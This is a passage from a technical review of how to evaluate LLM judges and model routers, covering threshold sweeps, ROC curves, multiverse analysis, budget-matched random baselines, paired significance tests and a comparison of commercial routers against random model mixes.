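The reasoning-failure rate can either rise or fall as the cut-off rises, so it is better evidence. It stayed roughly level, and for GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 it was still about 26 percent at cut-offs of 0.8 and above. At a cut-off of zero, this rate is the model's overall error rate. A level rate therefore means that a model is wrong about as often when it quotes the right passage as it is overall, which supports the researchers' claim that finding the evidence isn't enough. The results at different cut-offs are not independent, though, because every item that meets a strict cut-off also meets the looser ones.

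### JuryProbe's sweep and the panels it left out

Zhou and Lin varied two of the three cut-offs used to classify a JuryProbe panel as high-risk, moving the correlation cut-off from 0.10 to 0.25 and the lift cut-off from 1.25 to 2.00. The panel remained high-risk in all ten splits of both the Number and Entity families. They conclude that the result does not depend on a narrow choice of thresholds.

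That is true of these two families, but they were unlikely to change. Whether a result counts as close to a cut-off depends on its uncertainty as well as its distance. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (Tan, Rangwala and Maddix, 2026) uses this principle to decide when an engineer needs a slow simulation instead of a fast estimate of a quantity such as a car's drag. The system runs the simulation only if the uncertainty interval around the estimate crosses the design limit. A narrow interval near the limit can therefore trigger a simulation when a much wider one further away does not.

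The same comparison shows which JuryProbe families most needed a sweep. The third column below divides the distance between the average correlation and the 0.15 cut-off by the standard deviation across the ten splits:

| Family | Average correlation | Standard deviations above 0.15 | High-risk splits | In the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.385 | 8.4 | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| SciFact | 0.319 | 7.7 | 10 of 10 | No |
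| Entity | 0.348 | 3.2 | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| FEVER-Refutes | 0.306 | 2.1 | 8 of 10 | No |
| CREAK | 0.318 | 1.7 | 8 of 10 | No |
| Obvious-Number | 0.330 | 1.1 | 6 of 10 | No |
| Attribute | 0.265 | 1.0 | 8 of 10 | No |
| Self-Contained Contradiction | 0.082 | −1.3 | 0 of 10 | No |

The sweep covered two of the three families with the widest margins, and one of those two is the family that Zhou and Lin used to choose the cut-offs. They don't report varying the p-value cut-off of 0.05, and the Entity result is less secure against changes to it. Its ten p-values average 0.011, so at least one of them is above 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.01, also a common choice, the panel would have been high-risk in at most nine of the ten Entity splits.

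For the families with mixed results, the published averages suggest that the correlation cut-off was not the main problem. The ten Attribute p-values have a mean of 0.209 and a standard deviation of 0.417, which is what eight values near 0 and two near 1 would produce. A p-value near 1 arises when the calibration set contains no claim that all three judges missed. The lift is then zero, and the split fails two of the three conditions whatever the correlation. Zhou and Lin describe the two Attribute splits that were not high-risk as variation near the 0.15 threshold, but lowering the cut-off to 0.10 would probably not have made either one high-risk, even though one appears to have a high enough correlation.

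The test halves of those two splits support this reading. In each, two of the 150 corrupted claims (1.3 percent) fooled all three judges. The whole family therefore seems to have only two such claims, both of which landed in the test half in these splits. The chance of that is about one in four, so it should happen in two or three splits out of ten. The p-values show the same pattern, with about two values near 1 for CREAK and about four for Obvious-Number.

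A sweep of the calibration set's size would therefore reveal more here than a sweep of the correlation cut-off. Zhou and Lin report something close to one in a separate experiment on how quickly the pipeline detects a new kind of error. The table shows in how many of ten splits the panel was high-risk:

| Corrupted claims used for calibration | Number | Entity | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
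| 50 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 95 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Entity keeps its label at every threshold in the sweep but loses it in seven of ten splits when only 25 corrupted claims are available.

The choice of cut-offs probably matters most for FEVER-Refutes. Its p-values average 0.016, so none can be much above 0.16, and the two splits that were not high-risk must have come fairly close to being high-risk. Stricter cut-offs would probably also affect Attribute, whose average correlation is barely above 0.25, the top of the sweep's range.

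The label matters in practice. In the two Attribute splits that were not high-risk, JuryProbe accepted seven and six of the 150 corrupted claims. Rechecking every accepted claim would have reduced this to at most two and one, but would have required 127 and 117 references. A sweep is most useful for cases like these, where the margin is small and the decision has practical consequences, and much less useful for confirming that the clearest cases keep their labels.

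### Comparing two judges over their whole curves

A sweep matters more when the claim is that one judge is better than another. Each judge can accept more correct answers by lowering its threshold, but it will then accept more wrong ones too. Plotting a judge's true-accept rate against its false-accept rate at every threshold gives its ROC curve. An evaluator who tests each judge at a single threshold compares only one point from each curve.

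Suppose judge X has a threshold of five and judge Y a threshold of eight, and an evaluator reports that X accepts 90 percent of correct answers and Y only 70 percent. The full results for these invented judges are:

| Threshold | X: true-accept rate | X: false-accept rate | Y: true-accept rate | Y: false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
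| 6 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.48 |

Y is better at every threshold. At a threshold of six, Y accepts more correct answers than X does at five (92 percent against 90) and fewer wrong ones (35 percent against 50). X's reported figure was higher only because its threshold was more lenient.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, prove a general version of this for a different pair of measures. They edit a text and check whether the judge's verdict changes. *Invariance*, $S$, is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and *sensitivity*, $R$, is the share of meaningful edits that change it. They prove that one judge can have higher sensitivity than another at its chosen threshold and still be worse everywhere on the curve.

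The proof is by example. The first judge has $S = 1 - R$ at every threshold, and the second has $S = 1 - R + \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, here 0.05. If the first judge's threshold gives $R = 0.9$ and the second's gives $R = 0.1$, their invariances are 0.1 and 0.95. The first judge has nine times the sensitivity, yet at any sensitivity that both can reach, the second changes its verdict after fewer harmless edits. The first judge is no better than chance, because a judge that ignored the text and changed its verdict at random after 90 percent of edits would get the same two scores.

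The proposition proves that such reversals are possible but does not establish how common they are. The remedy is to compare whole curves, or to compare judges at the same value of one measure. Chen and colleagues take the second approach with seven judges that assess whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. With invariance held to at least 0.90, the judges had an overall invariance of 0.945 and a sensitivity of 0.319. Changing verdicts at random, at that invariance, would give a sensitivity of 0.055, so the judges respond to meaning, but they miss about two thirds of the edits that should change their verdict.

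Commercial judges rarely expose an internal threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore ask each judge for a graded score and apply their own cut-offs, so that all judges can be compared in the same way. The curve of results across cut-offs is only as fine as the scoring scale, so a judge that answers only "true" or "false" yields a single point.

Sometimes two judges' curves cross, so one judge is better at low false-accept rates and the other at high ones. Neither is better overall, and the evaluator should report the range in which each one is better.

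### What AUROC hides

Many evaluators avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A judge that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on any single threshold, but it averages over all of them, including many that nobody would use.

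Two judges with the same AUROC can be suited to opposite jobs. Suppose that judge C recognises half of the correct answers with certainty and gives the top score to those alone, while its scores for everything else are random. Judge D recognises half of the wrong answers with certainty, gives them the bottom score, and scores the rest at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.75:

| Requirement | Judge C | Judge D |
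|---|---|---|
| Accept no wrong answers | Accepts 50% of correct answers | Accepts no correct answers |
| Accept at most 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 50.5% of correct answers | Accepts 2% of correct answers |
| Accept every correct answer | Accepts every wrong answer | Accepts 50% of wrong answers |

A fact-checking service that must avoid false accepts needs C and would find D almost useless. A company that wants to discard obvious failures before people read the rest needs D. An evaluator who knows the intended use should therefore report the true-accept rate at the relevant false-accept rate, and include AUROC only as a supplement, if at all.

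AUROC also doesn't measure how good the threshold in use is, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were halved, AUROC would stay the same, but a fixed pass mark of seven out of ten would reject everything.

The figure also depends on which wrong items the test includes. Ravideshik and Kejriwal had language models match database entries without seeing another system's decision, and AUROC reached 0.98 to 1.00 for one system's output on entries with distinctive names. The non-matching pairs were random combinations of entries, most of which are presumably easy to tell apart. Pairs with similar names would be a harder and probably more realistic test.

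### Varying many choices at once

A pipeline involves other choices besides thresholds, and changing one choice at a time can miss a problem. Suppose chatbot A leads chatbot B by 4 points. A different pass mark would cut the lead by 3 points, and so would a different judge. Either change alone leaves A ahead by 1 point, but if the effects add, making both changes puts A 2 points behind.

A *multiverse analysis* recomputes the finding under every reasonable combination of choices. A *specification curve* plots the resulting estimates from lowest to highest and marks underneath which choices produced each one. Three options each for the judge, the prompt, the pass mark, the number of votes needed and the treatment of missing verdicts make 243 combinations. Only changes to the judge or the prompt require new model calls, so all 243 results can be computed from the stored scores of nine runs.

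Researchers have recently begun to hand this work to AI agents. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used four agents to test ten published studies from a management journal. The first agent lists the choices behind a study, and the second discards the options it considers invalid before anyone has seen an estimate. The third runs the remaining combinations, and the fourth reviews the third's work. The agents ran 1,755 estimates across the ten studies, at a cost of tens of dollars per study.

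The direction of an effect survived much more often than its statistical significance did. In one study, 95 percent of the valid combinations agreed with the published direction, but only 3 percent also had a p-value below 0.05. The figures were 100 and 30 percent in a second study and 22 and 0 percent in a third. In five of the ten studies, the published text included a claim of robustness that the study's own data did not support.

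A multiverse analysis can also identify which choice caused a disagreement. In a pilot experiment, Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents the same stock-market data. The agents' estimates of the yearly trend in trading volume had an interquartile range of 10.7 percentage points. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95 percent of the variance, and among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points. Knowing this is more useful than knowing the range, because a reader can then decide which measure fits the question.

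The main objection to multiverse analysis, which Gao and Xiao credit to Simonsohn and colleagues in 2020, is that counting combinations gives an unreasonable one as much weight as a good one. Even among reasonable options, the count depends on which values the evaluator put in the grid. In the personality benchmark, the top three were unchanged in 21 of 27 combinations, or 78 percent. Leaving out the strictest judge cut-off would make that 18 of 18, and leaving out the loosest would make it 12 of 18. The grid also counts some results twice. The rating cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6 select the same videos, because both require a model to get at least three of the five trait ratings right.

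Gao and Xiao discard invalid options first, which answers part of the objection but gives a lot of power to whoever decides which options are invalid. In three of the ten studies, the second agent rejected the option that produced the study's own main result, and the original authors might well dispute that.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, weight analyses by how often analysts would choose them. They have AI agents carry out many plausible analyses of the same data, then compute an *m-value*, the probability that such an analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. When 42 human teams analysed a shared dataset on immigration and support for the welfare state, 13.5 percent of their analyses fell in the most extreme 5 percent.

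That could mean that people selected striking results, or that they consider a wider range of methods than AI agents do, which Gao and Xiao observed in their pilot. An m-value measures how unusual an analysis is by the agents' standards, and an unusual analysis may still be the right one.

Miao and colleagues provide stronger evidence for choosing the range of thresholds before seeing the results. They told some agents to believe that immigration increases support for the welfare state and others that it reduces it. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups had nearly identical results in the first round but drifted apart as they saw more output, and the gap widened again when they chose a final model. A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Independent AI reviewers found no major error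 in 86 percent of the reports across this and three similar experiments, so a reader who saw only the chosen analysis would usually have had no reason to doubt it.

For an evaluation pipeline, the most useful output of a multiverse analysis is a list of the choices that reverse the finding, with the reason for preferring one option over another. Readers can check "A leads unless the pass mark is eight or higher" against their own use, whereas "A leads in 80 percent of combinations" depends on which combinations the analysis included.

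## Building a random baseline with the same budget

A routing rule can look good at every threshold in a sweep and still choose items no better than chance. Testing for this requires comparing the rule with budget-matched random routing. For most scores, one line of arithmetic gives the expected result of random routing.

### The expected score under random routing

Suppose a random draw picks a share $f$ of the items for the costly option. Each item then has a probability $f$ of getting its costly result and $1-f$ of getting its cheap one. For any score that averages over items, such as accuracy or a false-accept rate, the expected value is

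$$S_{\text{random}} = (1-f)\,S_{\text{cheap}} + f\,S_{\text{costly}}$$

where $S_{\text{cheap}}$ and $S_{\text{costly}}$ are the scores when every item gets the same option. The items don't have to be alike or independent, because the draw ignores them. For the company whose two models are right 70 and 90 percent of the time, $f = 0.5$ gives the 80 percent found earlier.

If the budget is in money, the evaluator first has to work out what share of items it covers. With mean costs of $c_1$ and $c_2$ per item and a budget of $B$ per item,

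$$f = \frac{B-c_1}{c_2-c_1}$$

If the company's cheap model costs 1 cent per question and the expensive one 11 cents, a budget of 4 cents gives $f = 0.3$ and an expected accuracy of 76 percent. This assumes that the expensive model replaces the cheap one. Many pipelines run the cheap model on everything before deciding what to escalate, so an escalated item costs $c_1 + c_2$. The escalated share is then $(B-c_1)/c_2$, or 0.27, and the expected accuracy falls to 75.5 percent.

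Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) report a simulation in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* that can be used to check the formula. They gave 250 school mathematics problems to a small model and a large one, which solved 37.2 and 48.4 percent of them. They then escalated random problems at a range of rates and averaged the accuracy over 20 draws at each rate. At the six rates they report between 17 and 89 percent, the formula's result is within 0.002 of their average accuracy. $S_{\text{costly}}$ has to be a measured score, because the large model solved fewer than half the problems, and an evaluator who assumed that escalation always produces the right answer would set the baseline far too high.

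### Reproducing JuryProbe's baseline by hand

Zhou and Lin include a random baseline that rechecks randomly chosen claims with references and uses as many judge calls as JuryProbe does. In the Number family, at three calls per claim, its 454 calls cover about 151 of the 300 test claims, so $f = 0.504$. Mixing the panel's own accept rates with those for a reference on every claim gives

$$\text{false accepts: } 0.496 \times 0.427 + 0.504 \times 0 = 0.212$$

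$$\text{true accepts: } 0.496 \times 0.581 + 0.504 \times 1 = 0.792$$

Zhou and Lin report exactly these figures. In the Entity family, 341 calls cover about 114 claims, so $f = 0.379$. The formula gives 0.074 for false accepts and 0.776 for true accepts, which also match the published values. If a paper leaves out a random baseline, a reader can calculate one the same way, as long as the paper gives the results for both options and the share of items escalated.

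The formula doesn't work directly for ratios such as precision or F1. For example, 15.7 percent of the Entity claims that the panel accepts are false, compared with none when it has a reference for every claim. Mixing these two percentages gives 9.8 percent for random routing. Mixing the two accept rates first and then dividing gives the correct figure, 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.776), or 8.7 percent.

Zhou and Lin also ran 100 random draws on each split. The formula already gives the mean, but the draws show how much a single draw can differ from it. In a typical Number split, the panel wrongly accepts 64 corrupted claims, and a random draw leaves about 32 of them unchecked, with a standard deviation of 3.6 claims. The false-accept rate from one draw therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.024 and usually falls between 0.165 and 0.26. The average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.0024.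 Zhou and Lin print 0.013 beside the rate, which is smaller than the spread of single draws because it measures how the averages vary from split to split.

Each random draw should pick a fixed number of items. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) does this and averages 100 draws at each budget. Selecting each item independently with probability $f$ gives the same mean number of items, but the number varies between draws. With 300 claims and $f = 0.504$, the number of rechecked claims would have a standard deviation of about nine, or 26 judge calls.

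### Why neither policy dominates

| Family | Policy | False-accept rate | True-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | JuryProbe | 0.000 | 0.581 |
| Number | Random routing | 0.212 | 0.792 |
| Entity | JuryProbe | 0.000 | 0.639 |
| Entity | Random routing | 0.074 | 0.776 |

Zhou and Lin correctly note that random routing with the same budget fails to eliminate false accepts, but it also accepts many more true claims, because it rechecks some that the panel had rejected. In a Number test set with 150 true and 150 false claims, it accepts about 32 more false claims than JuryProbe and about 32 more true ones. JuryProbe is therefore the better policy there only if a false accept does more harm than a true accept does good. In the Entity family, random routing accepts 11 more false claims and 21 more true ones, so JuryProbe is better only if a false accept does more than about 1.9 times as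 much harm as a true accept does good.

These ratios also appear in Zhou and Lin's cost analysis, which doesn't use the random baseline. They look for a price of references at which JuryProbe beats both using no references and using one for every claim. Such a price exists only if a false accept costs at least about 1 times (Number) or 1.9 times (Entity) what a true accept is worth. The results agree because random routing interpolates between those two alternatives.

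The ratio depends heavily on how common false claims are. If only one claim in ten were false and the panel's accept rates stayed the same, the panel would accept 57 percent of Number claims, and random routing would have the budget to recheck that many. A false accept would then have to do about 11.5 times as much harm as a true accept does good for JuryProbe to beat random routing. A service that fact-checks medical advice might well consider false accepts that harmful, while one that sorts trivia probably wouldn't.

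### What counts as the same budget

In JuryProbe, each rechecked claim takes three judge calls and one reference, so matching the baseline on either gives the same budget. Zhou and Lin put a judge call at about $0.000004 and treat the references as the main expense. When items need different numbers of calls or documents of different lengths, matching one unit no longer matches the others, and the evaluator should match whichever is scarce in practice. If that is time, the calculation has to include how long escalated items wait for the cheap model to run first.

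Each rule also needs its own baseline. Zhou and Lin test a rule that rechecks a claim only if the judges disagree, which takes 420 calls in the Number family. Random rechecking with the same number of calls gives a false accept rate of 0.228 and a true accept rate of 0.777. Comparing the rule with the 454-call random baseline would put the rule at a disadvantage, because that baseline rechecks 8 percent more claims.

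The budget should include the cost of deciding what to escalate. Pishehvar and colleagues escalate a problem when the small model's answers differ in meaning, which requires ten answers to every problem. If an answer from the large model costs 12 times as much as one from the small model, escalating 56 percent of problems costs as much as 16.7 small-model answers per problem (10 + 0.56 × 12). Using the large model for everything costs as much as 12. A random baseline with the same escalation rate has an accuracy of 43.5 percent, but the same budget would cover the large model on every problem, which gives 48.4 percent. Their rule solves 52.8 percent, so its lead falls from 9.3 points to 4.4. As Pishehvar and colleagues note, the factor of 12 is only the ratio of the two models' sizes, and real prices could differ.

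Gold labels for calibration also use budget, which is easy to overlook. JuryProbe uses 300 labelled claims to classify a panel. If a label uses as much budget as a reference and the service then checks 10,000 Number claims, the labels add 0.03 references per claim. That would let random routing recheck 53.4 percent of claims instead of 50.4 percent and lower its false-accept rate from 0.212 to 0.199. For a service that checks only a few hundred claims, the labels would use more budget than the references they save.

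When a model is priced by the length of its answers, evaluators also have to choose between matching realised cost and matching average cost. Suppose the expensive model costs 10 cents per question on average, but a rule escalates 200 questions with short answers that cost 5 cents each, for a total of $10. Random routing can escalate only 100 questions for the same money, but 200 if the evaluator counts every escalation at the average price. Matching realised cost makes the baseline easier to beat for a rule that tends to escalate questions with short answers, and researchers disagree about whether the rule should get credit for that.

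With more than two models, the evaluator has to choose which ones to mix. *SeLMRoute* (2026) uses a baseline that picks uniformly among all the candidates for each query. This ignores the budget, and a few expensive, weak candidates would make it easy to beat. *ROUTERBENCH* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) uses the best random mix for each budget, called the *zero router*. Suppose three models cost 1, 4 and 10 cents per question and are right 60, 66 and 90 percent of the time. With a budget of 4 cents per question, using the middle model for everything gives 66 percent, but sending a random third of the questions to the best model and the rest to the cheapest gives 70 percent, so a router with that budget should have to beat 70 percent.

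### Which items the draw can pick

About half the claims that random routing rechecks are ones the panel has already rejected. Checking those can rescue correct claims but can't remove a false accept. A draw from the accepted claims alone is therefore much more efficient at preventing false accepts, as these results for the Number family show:

| Claims rechecked | References | False-accept rate | True-accept rate |
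|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.427 | 0.581 |
| Random, from all claims | 76 | 0.319 | 0.687 |
| Random, from accepted claims | 76 | 0.214 | 0.581 |
| Random, from all claims | 151 | 0.212 | 0.792 |
| All accepted claims (JuryProbe) | 151 | 0.000 | 0.581 |
| All claims | 300 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Randomly rechecking 76 of the accepted claims gives about the same false-accept rate as randomly rechecking 151 claims from the whole set. At the same budget, drawing only from accepted claims is therefore the harder baseline to beat for a rule meant to prevent false accepts. It would be a poor baseline for a rule meant to recover correct claims that were rejected, because it doesn't change the true-accept rate. Rechecking only the 149 rejected claims would raise the true-accept rate to 1 and leave the false-accept rate at 0.427.

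With a budget of 151 references, a random draw from the accepted claims has to take all of them, so it makes the same decisions as JuryProbe. The comparison with unrestricted random routing therefore shows only that false accepts are found among accepted claims, which is true by definition. To show skill beyond that, a rule would have to recheck only some of the accepted claims and catch more false ones than a random draw of the same size from those claims.

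A restricted draw is also useful when some options are obviously unusable. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, study groups of AI agents that each propose an answer to a mathematics problem, after which the most confident agent speaks. Some proposals contain no readable answer, so their random baseline picks only among readable proposals, and they exclude the 13 percent of turns with no readable proposal. If the baseline could pick unreadable proposals, a rule could beat it just by skipping them.

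Drawing at random within each category can show whether a rule separates hard questions from easy ones or only separates the categories. Suppose a test has 500 arithmetic questions and 500 law questions. A cheap model gets 95 percent of the arithmetic and 45 percent of the law right, while an expensive model gets 95 percent of both right. A rule that escalates every law question reaches 95 percent overall, and random routing at the same cost reaches 82.5 percent. But a random draw that escalates the same share of each subject as the rule does would also escalate every law question and reach 95 percent. The rule usefully identifies the harder subject, but the test provides no evidence that it can separate hard law questions from easy ones.

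### A fixed rule as a second baseline

A rule can beat random routing without needing its more elaborate parts, so evaluators should also compare it with the simplest fixed rule that someone might use instead. For JuryProbe, that rule is to recheck every accepted claim, which should give the same results whenever the panel is high-risk. Zhou and Lin confirmed this on 34 high-risk splits (ten Number, ten Entity, eight Attribute and six Obvious-Number), where every reported figure was identical for both rules. None of JuryProbe's advantage over random routing in these splits therefore comes from the risk estimate.

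The two policies differ only when the estimate switches rechecking off, as it did for the self-contradictory claims. JuryProbe accepted 1.3 percent of the false claims in this family. Rechecking every accepted claim would have reduced this to 0.9 percent, but would have required about 85 references per split, or 28 percent of the claims. Zhou and Lin calculate that this would be worth doing only if a reference cost less than about 0.6 percent of the cost of a false accept. Switching rechecking off did save references, but they constructed this family to be easy for the panel, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown the estimate to be reliable at switching rechecking off for natural claims.

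The simplest rule depends on the task. In *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, Kumar and Saminathan (2026) compare routers with policies that send every task to the same price tier. Pishehvar and colleagues rank questions by estimated difficulty. For artificial arithmetic problems, the estimate is the number of digits times the number of operations, which a few lines of code can compute from the question.

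A fixed rule can also be much stronger than a random one. Ge (2026), in *Coverage, Not Credit*, divides a fixed amount of search effort among four modules of an AI agent to improve its performance. Giving most or all of each round's effort to the module blamed for the most failures led to an average success rate of 0.839 over training. When the favored module was chosen at random instead, the rate was 0.768, and when the effort was divided equally, it was 0.842. The random baseline was weak because it often neglected the module that needed work, so beating it by 7 points showed only that the blame signal avoided that mistake.

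### Testing whether the difference is real

The rule and its baseline use the same items, so an evaluator can compare them item by item. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the rule escalates item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $g_i$ be the item's score under the costly option minus its score under the cheap one. The rule's advantage over the expected random result is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-f)\,g_i = f(1-f)\left(\bar g_{\text{escalated}}-\bar g_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

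Here $\bar g_{\text{escalated}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{rest}}$ are the average gains for the items the rule escalates and for the rest. A rule beats random routing exactly when the items it escalates gain more from escalation, on average, than the others would have. Escalating hard items isn't enough, because an item that both models get wrong has a gain of zero.

Suppose the company improves its rule, still escalates 500 of 1,000 questions, and now gets 84 percent right instead of 80. Since $f(1-f)$ is 0.25, the difference in average gain must be 16 points. Escalation raises accuracy by 28 points on the questions the rule picks and would raise it by 12 on the rest. Comparing advantages at different escalation rates is misleading because $f(1-f)$ changes with the rate. With the same 16-point difference, a rule that escalates 5 percent of questions would beat random routing by only 0.8 points.

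If $f$ is treated as fixed, the standard error of $\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the values $(e_i-f)g_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If the expensive model is right whenever the cheap one is, the company's 4-point advantage has a 95 percent interval of ±1.4 points. Treating the two accuracies as separate samples would give ±3.4 points. Pairing narrows the interval because both policies get the same result on most questions. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) use paired intervals to compare commercial routers with random routing on 800 queries. Their intervals range from ±1.1 to ±2.8 points, compared with roughly ±4 for separate samples. The narrowest is for a router that, like its baseline, sends many queries to the same model.

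A bootstrap gives similar intervals without a formula. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) describes a paired version that resamples the test queries with replacement 10,000 times and recomputes the difference between two routers each time. It compares the five best routers on each benchmark and applies Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Five routers form ten pairs, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.005 instead of 0.05 to be significant. When items are related, the bootstrap should resample whole groups. Jiang and colleagues resample 421 groups of problems rather than thousands of individual turns.

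A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would do as well as the rule. The evaluator keeps the number of escalations fixed, shuffles which items get them, and recomputes the score. If $b$ of $m$ shuffles score at least as well as the rule, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. Each shuffle is a budget-matched random draw, so the draws used for a random baseline can also be used for this test. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100, so a few thousand draws are better. For routers that choose among several price tiers, Kumar and Saminathan keep the number of tasks in each tier fixed and shuffle the tasks among the tiers.

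When the data are separate training runs or groups of questions, a related test randomly reverses the sign of each paired difference. *SeLMRoute* uses it on groups of queries, and Ge on runs with different random seeds. With $n$ pairs there are $2^n$ combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$. This is 0.031 for six pairs and 0.0625 for five, so five pairs can't reach the usual 0.05 significance level however large the effect is.

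To conclude that a rule is no better than random, the evaluator has to name a margin too small to matter and show that the difference lies inside it. A non-significant result isn't enough. One common procedure tests separately whether the difference is above the lower limit and below the upper one. Kumar and Saminathan detected no advantage for the one router they tested in this way, but they could establish equivalence on only one of four benchmarks, and there only for a margin of 5 percentage points, not 3.

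### When the rule is the best of several

Researchers often try many routing rules and report the one that did best on the test set. The fair comparison is then with the best of equally many random draws. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, derive this baseline for classifiers that guess. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one random classifier gets at most $k$ of $n$ items right, the probability that the best of $t$ gets at most $k$ right is $F(k)^t$. The expected accuracy of the best is therefore

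$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t-F(k-1)^t\right]$$

On 100 items with two possible answers each, one random classifier has an expected accuracy of 50 percent, and the best of ten has an expected accuracy of 57.5 percent.

The same formula works for routing if $F$ describes the number of items the pipeline gets right under random routing. Suppose that on a 100-question version of the company's test, the cheap model gets 70 right and the expensive one gets the same 70 plus another 20. Escalating 50 questions at random gets 80 right on average, and the best of ten such draws gets 83.1 on average. So if the best of ten candidate rules scores 83 percent, that is no evidence of skill. With 1,000 questions, the best of ten random draws would get only about 81 percent. These figures assume the ten candidates are unrelated. If the rules mostly escalate the same items, they behave like fewer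 attempts, and the baseline is somewhat too strict.

The stricter baseline can change conclusions. Yauney and Mimno tested six small language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts in each experiment. The best prompt beat the ordinary random baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it did not beat the score expected from the best of the same number of random classifiers. The stricter baseline applies only to the items used to make the choice, so if the researcher tests the chosen rule once on new items, the ordinary random baseline is the right comparison.

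## What random baselines have shown about routers and escalation rules

When researchers compare a router with random routing at the same cost, the router often loses. An early case dates from 2024, when Hu and colleagues published ROUTERBENCH, a collection of stored model answers for testing routers. According to Wang and colleagues, none of the learned routers in that study beat the zero router, its random mix of efficient models. (A learned router uses past results to predict which model will answer a query well.)

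The zero router, which mixes models at random, can't be more accurate than its best model, because a mix always scores somewhere between its members. A router can be more accurate than the best model if different models are good at different queries, and it then beats every random mix, whatever the mix's budget. A router that is less accurate than the best model but costs less may still beat a random mix of the same cost.

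### Six commercial routers against a mix of two models

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues, all of the AI company Fastino Labs, published a test of six commercial routers in 14 settings. They used 800 queries, 100 from each of eight categories such as coding, mathematics and office work. For each query, they recorded which model the router picked, then ran that model themselves, graded the answer and noted its cost. Prices and grading were therefore the same for every router.

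The baseline picks at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that its expected cost equals the router's. Wang and colleagues chose this pair from 26 models, Gemini because it is strong for its price and Opus because it was the most accurate. The last two columns give the router's accuracy minus that of a random mix, in percentage points, with 95 percent paired intervals:

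| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 queries | Accuracy | Against Gemini and Opus | Against two GPT-5.6 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter Auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 ± 2.1 | −3.9 ± 2.2 |
| OpenRouter Auto, high | $68.83 | 77.9% | −4.0 ± 2.0 | −2.9 ± 2.3 |
| OpenRouter Auto, extra high | $59.04 | 78.5% | −3.3 ± 2.0 | −2.2 ± 2.2 |
| OpenRouter Auto Beta, medium | $9.54 | 73.5% | −7.7 ± 2.5 | −4.1 ± 2.5 |
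| OpenRouter Auto Beta, high | $23.50 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.5 | −6.1 ± 2.3 |
| OpenRouter Auto Beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
| Azure, balanced | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 ± 2.6 | −5.1 ± 2.5 |
| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 | −1.3 ± 1.7 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.7 | −6.0 ± 2.5 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 2.1 |
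| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 | +0.1 ± 2.1 |
| Nadir, two tiers | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 | +0.4 ± 2.4 |
| Nadir, three tiers | $114.83 | 80.6% | −1.8 ± 1.2 | −0.1 ± 2.4 |
| OrcaRouter, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 | −8.0 ± 2.6 |

None of the 14 settings beats the Gemini and Opus mix, and 13 are significantly worse. The exception is vLLM Semantic Router, which had an advantage because Wang and colleagues fitted it to 2,508 training queries from the same sources as the test. At least ten of the 13 differences remain significant after Holm's correction for 14 comparisons.

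This baseline's accuracy hardly depends on the budget. Gemini is only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and costs 96 percent less, so the mix scores about 81 percent at $10 per thousand queries and only 82.5 percent at $120. Most of these routers were less accurate than a baseline that performs very much like Gemini alone. Using only Gemini would have cost less than any of the 14 settings and been about as accurate as the best of them.

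Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and some routers didn't yet offer it when Wang and colleagues queried them on August 25 and 26. As a control, they compared the routers that lacked it with a random mix of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna and the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol, both from a series that OpenAI released on July 9. When each router is compared with the appropriate pair, five settings are statistically indistinguishable from random routing, nine are still worse, and none is significantly better.

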